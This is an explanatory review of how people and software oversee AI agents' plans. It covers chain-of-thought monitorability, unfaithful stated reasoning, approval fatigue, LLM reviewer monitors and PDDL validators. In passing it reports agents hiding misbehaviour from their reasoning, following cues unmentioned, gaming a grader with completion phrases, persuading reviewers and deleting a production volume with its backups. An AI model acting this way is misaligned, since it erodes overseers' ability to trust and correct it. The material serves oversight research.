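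OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing out their steps, and some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, but predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

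This is awkward for developers because better text prediction is one of their main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks AI companies to publish evidence on it from their own models. The post also notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design, which passes the network's internal state through the same layers several times so that it can do more steps before it writes anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

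Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it. When the model worked backward on the cosine problem, its reasoning ended in its answer, so it would predict that answer perfectly.

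Future models may not reason in text at all. Experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether designs that keep all reasoning in the network's internal state will replace today's. The institute thinks oversight methods mostly work well on current systems but depend on features, such as reasoning in text, that developers could abandon.

### What a reviewer can infer

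When the written reasoning supports a plan, the reviewer can check the argument. Suppose the delivery robot's agent writes that the robot needs an empty gripper to open the lab door, so it should open the door before it fetches the parcel. The reviewer can look up the precondition for opening the door. If the agent is right about the gripper, this is a good reason to open the door first, whether or not it influenced the agent's choice. Longer or more fluent reasoning may make the reviewer more confident, but it adds nothing unless it contains more facts the reviewer can check.

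The same text is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the plan. Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, and in 20 of them it follows a misleading cue, such as an outdated comment in a file. Suppose also that its reasoning never mentions the cue unless the agent followed it. The reviewer sets aside the plans whose reasoning mentions the cue. How many of the remaining plans are affected depends on how often the agent mentions a cue it has followed:

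| Agent mentions the cue | Plans left | Plans left that followed the cue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| 39% of the time | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| 90% of the time | 82 | 2 | 2% |

If there is a 20 percent chance that an agent followed a cue, finding no mention of the cue in its reasoning lowers that chance only to 16 percent, assuming the agent mentions cues it follows as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Anthropic's test. If agents mentioned such cues 90 percent of the time, the absence of a mention would be good evidence that the agent hadn't followed the cue. Nobody knows the rate for plans by current agents, and it probably differs between cues that are quick to follow and cues that require long reasoning.

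Reasoning that counts against a plan deserves more weight. In this example, every plan whose reasoning mentions the cue followed it. Real models also write down ideas that they later reject, so the reviewer should check whether the agent dropped the idea. But if the agent wrote that a volume is "probably" used only for testing, the reviewer should look up the volume before approving its deletion, even though the guess may be right.

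A plan can still be good when the stated reasoning gives no grounds for one of its steps. The model may have made the choice internally, and the door-first plan works with no explanation at all. The reviewer then has to check that step another way. It is more worrying if the reasoning supports one action and the agent takes another, because then the text did not determine what the agent did, and the reviewer has less reason to rely on it for the next step.

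A reviewer who can run the agent in a copy of the system can also test a stated reason the way Anthropic tested hints. If the agent writes that it is deleting a volume because the volume belongs to staging, the reviewer can relabel the volume as production, change nothing else and run the agent again. If the agent still deletes the volume, its choice did not depend on that reason.

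## How people judge plans written by language models

Most users don't have the patience to run an agent a second time to test one of its reasons. They usually read the plan, or the next command, and decide whether to let the agent go ahead. In an experiment with 248 people, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones. In another, paid testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. People seem to judge better when they know the rules a plan must obey, and some catch unwanted choices when software points them out, but this takes effort.

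### Six errands for an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked through six errands with an agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The bank, airline and other services were simulated. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which solved none of the planning competition tasks. The agent wrote a numbered plan, and the software turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency.

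The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group only watched. Another could edit the plan before the agent started, a third could approve or change each action as the agent went along, and a fourth could do both.

The plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip were good. The other three had flaws:

| Errand | Flaw in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Both transactions are in one main step | The agent buys the euros and stops |
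| Pay off a credit card | No step looks up the full card number | The agent uses the last five digits |
| Book a TV repair | The last step, notifying the user, matches none of the agent's tools | In the researchers' example, the agent books the repair twice |

The currency plan reads well, with both transactions in the right order and the right amounts. It is flawed only because the software carries out one action per main step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it at the right moment, just as a reader of the parcel-first plan has to think of the gripper when the robot reaches the door.

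### The calibrated-trust score

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. They counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with a grade of 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower grade. These are the shares of calibrated answers:

| Errand | Grade of the agent's plan | Watched only | Approved actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
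|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Credit card | 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| TV repair | 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarms | 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flights | 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trip | 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans saw the same ones, so the scores show directly how many people trusted each plan. For example, a score of 0.11 on a flawed plan means that 89 percent of the group trusted it. On average, 87 percent trusted the flawed plans, the same share as for the good ones.

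He and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.72) between the quality of a plan and calibrated trust. That sounds as if good plans help people judge, but the score would produce such a correlation even if nobody judged at all. If people trust a share t of all plans regardless of quality, and a share g of the plans are good, the expected score is

tg + (1 − t)(1 − g)

With t = 0.87 and half the plans good, this comes to 0.50, almost exactly the average in the experiment. If 95 percent of the plans were good, the same people would score 0.83. A better model would therefore make its users look much better calibrated, even if they still couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one.

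The score has another weakness. The question was about the outcome, but the researchers marked the answers by the quality of the plan, and the two often came apart. These are the figures for the group that only watched:

| Errand | Trusted the plan | Agent got the errand right |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 87% | 98% |
| Alarms | 94% | 95% |
| Credit card | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 90% | 44% |
| Trip | 81% | 6% |
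| Currency | 89% | 0% |

Someone who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated, although the agent succeeded 78 percent of the time. The appendix describes the missing card number as fatal, which is hard to reconcile with that success rate. The trip plan was good, but the agent then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Marking the answers by outcome would still not make the participants look well calibrated, because slightly more of them trusted the currency plan, which never worked, than the flight plan, which nearly always did.

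### Editing plans and approving actions

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Some split the overloaded step in the currency plan, which raised the success rate on that errand from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But editing lowered the average grade across all six plans from 3.8 to about 3.7, mainly because people damaged plans that had been fine. The success rate for the alarm plan was 95 percent in the group that only watched and 75 percent in the group that only edited.

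Approving the actions one by one helped more on the trip, because participants could see the agent choose the wrong itinerary and stop it. Success rose from 6 to 23 percent, but most people still let the mistake through. Over all the errands, the group that both edited and approved succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the group that only watched, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

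People who worked on the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans afterwards. The calibrated-trust scores show no sign that this loss of confidence fell mainly on the flawed plans, where it would have been useful. Participants who knew language models well trusted the agent more, and those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether an errand had gone right.

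He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". This is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment had no badly written plans for comparison. People who had forgotten the rule about main steps, or who say yes to most things, would have given the same answers. The three flawed plans were also for the three errands that a pilot group had rated riskiest, so the effects of risk and flaws cannot be separated.

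### A puzzle with known rules

People did better in a smaller study that taught them the rules of a puzzle. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Thirty people took a demonstration session and then judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be wrong.

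With the basic GPT-4o planner, participants correctly accepted or rejected an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans (76 percent). Accepting every plan would have scored 50 percent. This fits the idea that checking a plan requires knowing its preconditions and effects, since this puzzle has only a few and anyone can follow the balls from room to room. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including the length of the plans and what people had to decide.

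Participants scored higher still with the classical planner, averaging 1.76 out of 2, and trusted it much more. All its plans were correct, so a participant who accepted every plan would have scored 2, and the higher score is not evidence that people judged its plans more carefully.

Another version of the GPT-4o planner came with explanations, which also raised the score to 1.76. Before deciding, participants read whether the plan was right and, if not, what had gone wrong, such as a ball that never reached its room. The researchers had prepared this feedback themselves, so the explanations were closer to a validator's report than to a model's account of its own plan. Surprisingly, participants still misjudged about one plan in eight. The explanations did not significantly change how much participants trusted the planner.

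In the last version, participants chose a line in the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from there. Average trust after this step was 4.45 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the basic planner, while correct judgements fell to 1.38 out of 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that people assume a revised plan must be a corrected one. Their concern is reasonable, but neither difference is statistically significant, so this study of 30 people doesn't confirm it. The same model that made the mistakes also wrote the revisions, so a revision alone was a poor reason to trust a plan more.

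### The formats people prefer

People may judge a plan poorly because of its format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and showed the solutions to 50 students in six formats. These included plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a breakdown of the problem into smaller questions. They planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked the students where it was.

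| Format | Voted most helpful | False alarms | Noticed a planted error | Pointed to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
| Reusable template | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
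| Several solutions and a vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |

A false alarm means that a student saw an error in a correct solution. The last column covers only students who named a step.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but check plain step-by-step text better. The counts support only part of this. Plans beat step-by-step text by only two votes, and their higher rate of false alarms comes from three extra mistakes, which could well be luck. Students noticed planted errors about equally often in every format. There is stronger evidence that format affected whether they found the right step, which they did in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step text and 12 of 21 with plans. But students located errors nearly as well when the problem was split into smaller questions, so structure alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Some of the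 planted errors may also have been harder to locate than others.

The students noticed more than 90 percent of the errors planted in arithmetic plans, whereas only about 13 percent of people distrusted the flawed plans for errands such as changing a bank account. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the students had nearly everything they needed on the page and that the researchers had asked them to look for an error.

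### Ninety-seven percent approval

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command or make a change. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

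If 97 percent of the commands are harmless, approving 97 percent of them may be exactly right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove over-trust. To test for over-trust, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about.

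Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The obvious explanation is what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop reading.

The testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. Anthropic also published the figures to promote a replacement for permission requests. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is strong evidence that attention fades, because the stakes were low for the early requests too.

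Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A user may reject a plan only because they have thought of something better, so not every rejection is a detected mistake. Still, the rate suggests that people who know their own project and face one decision instead of dozens don't approve everything, unlike the participants in the errands experiment. Approving plans can't replace checking commands, though, because an agent may decide on a step only after it starts work, as PocketOS's agent did.

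Anthropic was promoting a replacement in which a second language model reviews the commands. In the same study, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the reviewing model missed 17 percent, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

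This reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the software removes everything the agent has written about them. Anthropic chose this partly so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. When Anthropic's engineers left in the agent's text and the agent's tool output, the reviewer did worse on the 52 cases. The sample is small, and the extra length may partly explain the result. Still, the explanations that Anthropic withholds from this reviewer are much of what a human reviewer reads.

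### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the damage lasts longer than a session and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator loses practice but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when practice matters most.

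One argument is that people who review agents' work take shortcuts because they face more text than they can read. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. On this account, reviewers also become worse at spotting mistakes, because the agent does the work and they get less practice. If developers then train the agent on the reviewers' approvals, it learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim.

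The evidence is stronger for fatigue, which the planted commands measure directly, than for a lasting loss of skill. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' self-reports, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. These findings make the loss plausible, but they don't measure how much worse someone gets at reviewing agents after a year of doing it. A better test would plant errors in the work that the same reviewers check over many months, and compare those reviewers with colleagues who still do the job by hand.

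The last step, in which training rewards whatever tired reviewers approve, is a hypothesis, and the three researchers call it a potential feedback loop. Something similar has happened with an automatic grader. The Qwen Team's model learned to add phrases about successful completion because they raised its grades, and such phrases may work nearly as well on tired reviewers.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions and track a whole plan as it runs. This is a good reason to expect people to learn more slowly, but it doesn't prove that they can't learn. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that some have learned where to focus their attention.

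The researchers also dispute the objection that better agents will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that a system flexible enough to serve different users will always fail some of them. Bainbridge's irony also gets worse as agents improve, because a reviewer who sees one bad plan in a thousand gets very little practice at recognising them.

The researchers propose many remedies, several of which don't depend on the reviewer being alert. An organisation can enforce breaks, rotate people between reviewing and doing the work, and ensure that whoever approves an agent's output doesn't benefit from approving it. It can also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give reviewers a rest when they start to miss them. The researchers concede that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the results for other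 purposes.

Other remedies make reviewers think first, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. Users may dislike this, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that allow over-reliance.

### Showing what the agent decided

A request such as "build a sign-up page for a shared dinner" leaves hundreds of choices open, and the agent makes most of them without mentioning it. A scientist quoted in *Atlas*, a 2026 paper on long agent runs, calls such moments "forks in the road". The paper reports that every scientist interviewed delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their research question.

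*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reports an experiment on data analysis with 48 people. Participants rarely considered on their own what else the agent could have done. They over-relied on it less often when a diagram showed the paths it hadn't taken.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tried showing people the agent's choices while it was still working. Their program, Sidecar, appears beside the agent's chat window and follows the agent's reasoning, its code and the video frames it produces. Sidecar lists decisions that the user's request didn't specify, such as a layout or a formula for the number of dishes, and suggests ideas to explore. It can't change the agent's work.

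Sixteen employees of a technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. Six people discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. One, who was building a game, realised from the list what kind of game it was going to be and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

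Participants also felt more involved and spent less of the waiting time in other browser tabs (13 percent, compared with 35 percent). But their median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 on a 7-point scale. Some of that effort went into thinking about the task, and some into working out what the suggestions meant. One designer had no use for decisions about algorithms and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing, so a list of every choice would have helped her only slightly.

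Pu and colleagues didn't plant bad decisions, so nobody knows how many unwanted decisions the participants missed. Each person used Sidecar for about 15 minutes, and five gave its novelty as one reason for engaging with it. After a few weeks, people might ignore the list as they ignore permission requests.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026), from Amazon Web Services, presents a log that ranks the tools an agent used by how much each influenced its recommendation. A user can exclude a tool and run the agent again to test whether the recommendation depended on it. Of the 50 people who tried the log, 92 percent approved of it. Their approval doesn't show that the log helped them find errors, since the students who voted for the plan format liked it but were no better at finding errors in it.

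### When to skip the check

Participants in the errands experiment could not lose real money. They earned an extra five pence for each good plan and each correct result, so they had little financial reason to read carefully. People would presumably check a plan for their own 10,000 euros more closely, but they might still miss the flaw, because careful reading would not remind them of a forgotten rule about how the software treats main steps. Interviews with daily users suggest that some give up checking for this reason. One of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

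GPT-3.5 is also far behind today's agents, so the success rates in that experiment are out of date. The findings about how people judge plans may be less outdated, although blindly trusting a plan now works out more often.

Trusting an agent's commands without checking them is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a share p of the commands are dangerous, a reviewer catches a share d of those, and each one that gets through wastes L hours of work. Checking a command then saves p × d × L hours on average. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each miss wastes 10 hours, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, like the testers, saves about 5 seconds per check, so a check that takes longer than that isn't worth making. For a reviewer who catches 89 percent, the limit is about 32 seconds.

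If the loss is 1,000 hours, as it might be when a company's database disappears, even the first reviewer saves about 8 minutes per check. Quickly approving a command without reading it is reasonable in most cases, but here it is a serious mistake. Reading the command would be better, and spending the 8 minutes on a more reliable check, such as looking up which environments use the volume, would be better still.

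The calculation depends on knowing roughly how bad a failure would be, which can be as hard to judge as the plan itself. It is often easier to find out whether someone can undo the action. Anthropic's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse such edits with version control. A user could apply the same rule by hand, approving reversible steps freely and carefully checking the few that aren't. The user wouldn't need to understand why the agent chose a step, but would need to know which steps are reversible. PocketOS found out only afterwards that its backups had been on the same volume as its data.

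## Checking plans against an explicit model

A human reviewer can forget a rule or stop reading, but a validator checks every precondition at every step of every plan. Researchers have therefore proposed that language models suggest plans and other programs check them. This works well on planning puzzles, and language models can now write much of the table the check needs. But a plan can pass the check and still do harm if the table leaves something out.

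### Propose, test, send back

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a plan, several critics test it, and a controller combines their objections into the next prompt. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, including its preconditions, timing and budget. The validator VAL can do this for plans in PDDL. Soft critics judge style and preference, and may themselves be language models. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the rounds run out.

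With the delivery robot, it might go like this:

1. The language model proposes the parcel-first plan.
2. VAL stops at step 4 because the gripper is full.
3. The controller adds this objection to the prompt.
4. The model proposes putting the parcel on the corridor floor, opening the door and picking the parcel up again. VAL accepts.
5. A soft critic objects to leaving parcels on the floor, and the model proposes the door-first plan.

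People help at the start by working with the language model on the table of actions and making the goal precise. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep them out of the loop of drafting and checking plans. Checking every draft would take too much of their time, and someone who keeps prompting until a plan looks right may be doing the planning without noticing.

A checker such as VAL can reject bad plans, but the language model still has to generate a good one. With feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, up from about a third without feedback. It reached 70 percent on Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, but only about 10 percent on Mystery Blocksworld, where it rarely generated a good plan. On a travel-planning test, critics that checked budgets and other constraints raised GPT-3.5's success rate about sixfold, but from only 0.7 percent.

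The loop doesn't depend on the paper's claim that language models can't plan, which is out of date. A stronger model needs fewer rounds, and VAL still catches the plans that the model gets wrong.

### When the model checks itself

Having the language model check its own plan would be simpler, and it might work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL checked them.

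As the checker, GPT-4 approved a plan for 92 of the tasks, and 38 of those plans were invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues report that it approved 84 percent of invalid plans, but they counted only the last plan for each task. Because the loop stops at the first approval, they left out the bad plans that GPT-4 had already rejected. At an average of 3.48 plans per task, it must have rejected about 250 of roughly 350. Its error rate per plan was therefore probably much lower than 84 percent, though two in five of the plans it approved still didn't work.

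An imperfect checker is least reliable on hard tasks, where few of the proposed plans are valid. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and 10 percent of invalid ones. If half of the proposals are valid, about 9 percent of the accepted plans are invalid, but if only one proposal in 20 is valid, that share rises to about 66 percent.

A reliable verdict on a plan seems to matter more than a detailed explanation of its errors. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 tasks when VAL's feedback covered only whether each plan was valid. It solved 43 when the feedback also identified the first error, a difference that could be chance. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) reports that a model can do well without criticism if it makes many guesses and a sound verifier picks out a correct one.

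Later results for self-checking are much better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. The last column of the table below shows the model's improvement from checking itself as a share of its improvement with a validator.

| Task | Single attempt | Model checks itself | Validator checks | Share of validator's gain |
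|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 in 2023 | 40% | 55% | 88% | 31% |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Rooms with keys, harder tasks | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In the best Blocksworld result, Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. Its most common remaining mistake was approving a bad plan.

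Most of the improvement came from the instructions. The prompt gave Gemini the table of actions and told it to look up each action's preconditions, test them, and write out the new state. This raised its score on a set of 1,000 Blocksworld tasks from about 56 to 79.5 percent. Removing the table lowered the score to 74.4 percent, and removing the numbered instructions as well lowered it to 64 percent. When the prompt only asked Gemini to reason through the plan and judge it, the score was 57.5 percent, hardly better than with no check.

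Gemini therefore did best when it worked through the checks that VAL performs. Even without the table, it could do fairly well in Blocksworld, whose rules appear widely in its training text. An agent checking a plan that involves a colleague's new script lacks that advantage, and a false belief about the script could mislead it in both planning and checking.

Some agents audit their own reasoning before they act on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes several lines of reasoning, looks for faults such as missing assumptions and unmet preconditions, and repairs only the faulty steps. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning had no detected faults 81 percent of the time with this method, compared with 25 percent for ordinary written reasoning. But the agent's accuracy on those questions was about the same with the audit (43.7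 percent) as without it (43.8 percent). The researchers used the same auditing procedure to repair the reasoning and to grade it, so the fall in detected faults is weak evidence that the reasoning improved. They tested small models on question answering, and larger models might audit plans more successfully.

### Language models that write the table

Someone has to write the table of preconditions and effects before VAL can use it. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the preconditions and effects in PDDL from short descriptions of 41 actions, including those of a one-armed household robot.

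Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in more than 400 entries. Only three were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual errors about what an action requires or changes. For example, GPT-4 left out that the robot can't pick up an object with something else stacked on it, and that the robot can no longer pick up food after mashing it. The students explained the errors in English, and GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual ones after 59 messages.

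The researchers then used the corrected tables in two ways. In one, GPT-4 proposed plans and VAL sent back the errors. In the other, GPT-4 only translated the user's request into a formal goal, and a classical planner called Fast Downward found the plan.

| Method | Household tasks solved | Logistics tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with VAL's feedback | 48% | 33% |
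| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

Newer systems do the whole job without human corrections. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models turn a request into PDDL and repair it for up to four rounds using error messages from a validator. A classical planner then solves it. These are the success rates on four parts of PlanBench, from the May 2026 version of the paper:

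| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (trucks and crates) | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.4 improves greatly with the planner, while Gemini 3 Flash does not improve because it already performs well without it. A language model did the grading, and the success rate on a task varied by up to 12 points across three gradings of the same results. That variation is far too small to explain GPT-5.4's improvement. For Gemini, the remaining benefit is that a person can read and check the PDDL file.

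Translation can also lower scores. With the planner, GPT-5.4's score on scheduling meetings fell from 85.3 to 81.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's score on hard Sokoban puzzles fell from 76 to 68 percent. La Malfa and colleagues find that their method helps most with long sequences of actions and least with satisfying many constraints at once.

Very large tasks cause a different problem, because one sentence about 10,000 numbered blocks can stand for tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, had models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. The best models then described the tasks correctly at every size tested, up to 100 blocks. However, the researchers supplied the table of actions, so the models had to write only the starting state and the goal. The planner ran out of time on the largest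 tasks, and the researchers counted a correct description as a success even when there was no plan.

### Models in words and diagrams

An agent can also write its table in ordinary language. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) tell a language model to first list the objects, the facts that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, and only then to plan. They report fewer broken constraints than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but their evidence is their own ratings, such as "low" and "medium", of examples they selected. The better reason to use the method is that a reviewer can check the list before there is a plan.

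A person can supply the causal model instead. In *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning*, Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to assemble and repair seven objects, including a wall lamp, a bicycle and a toilet. They added a diagram showing which parts of each object affect which others. When the language model proposed an action that the diagram didn't support, the system usually chose a supported one. The diagram's connections had a weight of 0.9 and confidence in the language model was assumed to be 0.7, so a first proposal from outside the diagram scored (1 − 0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4.

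In one repair task, the plan from OpenAI's o3-mini included inspecting the connection between the bulb and the body of the lamp. Most lamps have a socket there, but in this one the bulb was connected directly to the cord, as the prompt implied. With the diagram, o3-mini's average repair score for the lamp rose from 57 to 90 percent of the maximum. Across all seven objects, the diagrams raised its scores by 8 percent for assembly and 10 percent for repairs.

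The researchers drew the diagrams and also decided which assemblies and repairs were correct, so the diagrams were probably more accurate than most users' would be. The system also blocked actions the model had already tried. GPT-4o often repeated itself, so some of its much larger gains came from this blocking rather than from causal information.

### Rules that ordinary users can set

Few people will write PDDL to plan a dinner party, so *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users check rules in plain English. GPT-4 drafts a plan and picks out the rules in the user's request. It translates the rules into formal notation, then back into English so the user can confirm or correct each one and set its strictness with a slider. GPT-4 also translates the plan into formal notation, and a model checker, a program that tests every state the plan passes through, checks it against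 the rules. If the plan breaks any rules, the model checker reports which ones and GPT-4 drafts another.

In one example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives, A, B and C, to another room one at a time. A and B must never be alone together, and neither must B and C. After several plans fail, the user in the example lowers the slider for the one-at-a-time rule to 50 percent. This is unnecessary because a plan exists that obeys every rule:

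1. Take B across and return alone.
2. Take A across and bring B back.
3. Take C across and return alone.
4. Take B across again.

One participant in the user study learned from the system's suggestions that the counsellor could bring someone back. But the slider makes it easy to give up a safety rule just because GPT-4 hasn't found the right plan.

In the study, 12 people tried versions of the system with different features removed. They rated the full version higher than unchecked GPT-4 for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. The researchers measured opinions and did not count how many plans were correct. When participants couldn't correct the translated rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong, so at least some people notice a bad rule when they see it in English.

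Users would have more trouble spotting a bad formula. The sample formula printed in the paper for the counsellor's task forbids the two bad pairings in the waiting room "until" all four people are there. All four are there at the start, so every plan satisfies the formula before anybody moves. The working system may have used a better version, but a user who saw only the English rule couldn't have told which version it used.

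### How a harmful plan passes

A missing effect in a table is just as hard to see. Suppose an agent has to free some disk space while keeping a backup available, and the table includes this action:

```
(:action delete-volume
  :parameters (?v)
  :precondition (volume-exists ?v)
  :effect (and (not (volume-exists ?v)) (space-free)))
```

The agent plans to delete a volume that also holds the backups.

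| | Space free | Backup available |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Yes |
| After deletion, according to the table | Yes | Yes |
| After deletion, in reality | Yes | No |

The validator accepts the plan because the table doesn't list any effect on backups when the volume is deleted. PocketOS lost access to its ordinary backups through the kind of effect the table omits. If someone adds "not backup-available" to the effects, the validator will reject the same plan. But if the goal includes only free space and not available backups, the validator will accept the plan even with the corrected table.

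A classical planner may be more likely than a language model to run into gaps in the table, because it looks for any sequence of actions the table allows, however odd. In the household experiment by Guan and colleagues, planners sometimes had the robot put an unused knife on the toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did. The table had no rule against it, but GPT-4's training text reflects how people normally behave in kitchens. This is a reason to let the language model propose plans even when a planner is better at finding valid ones.

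### Checking once or checking every time

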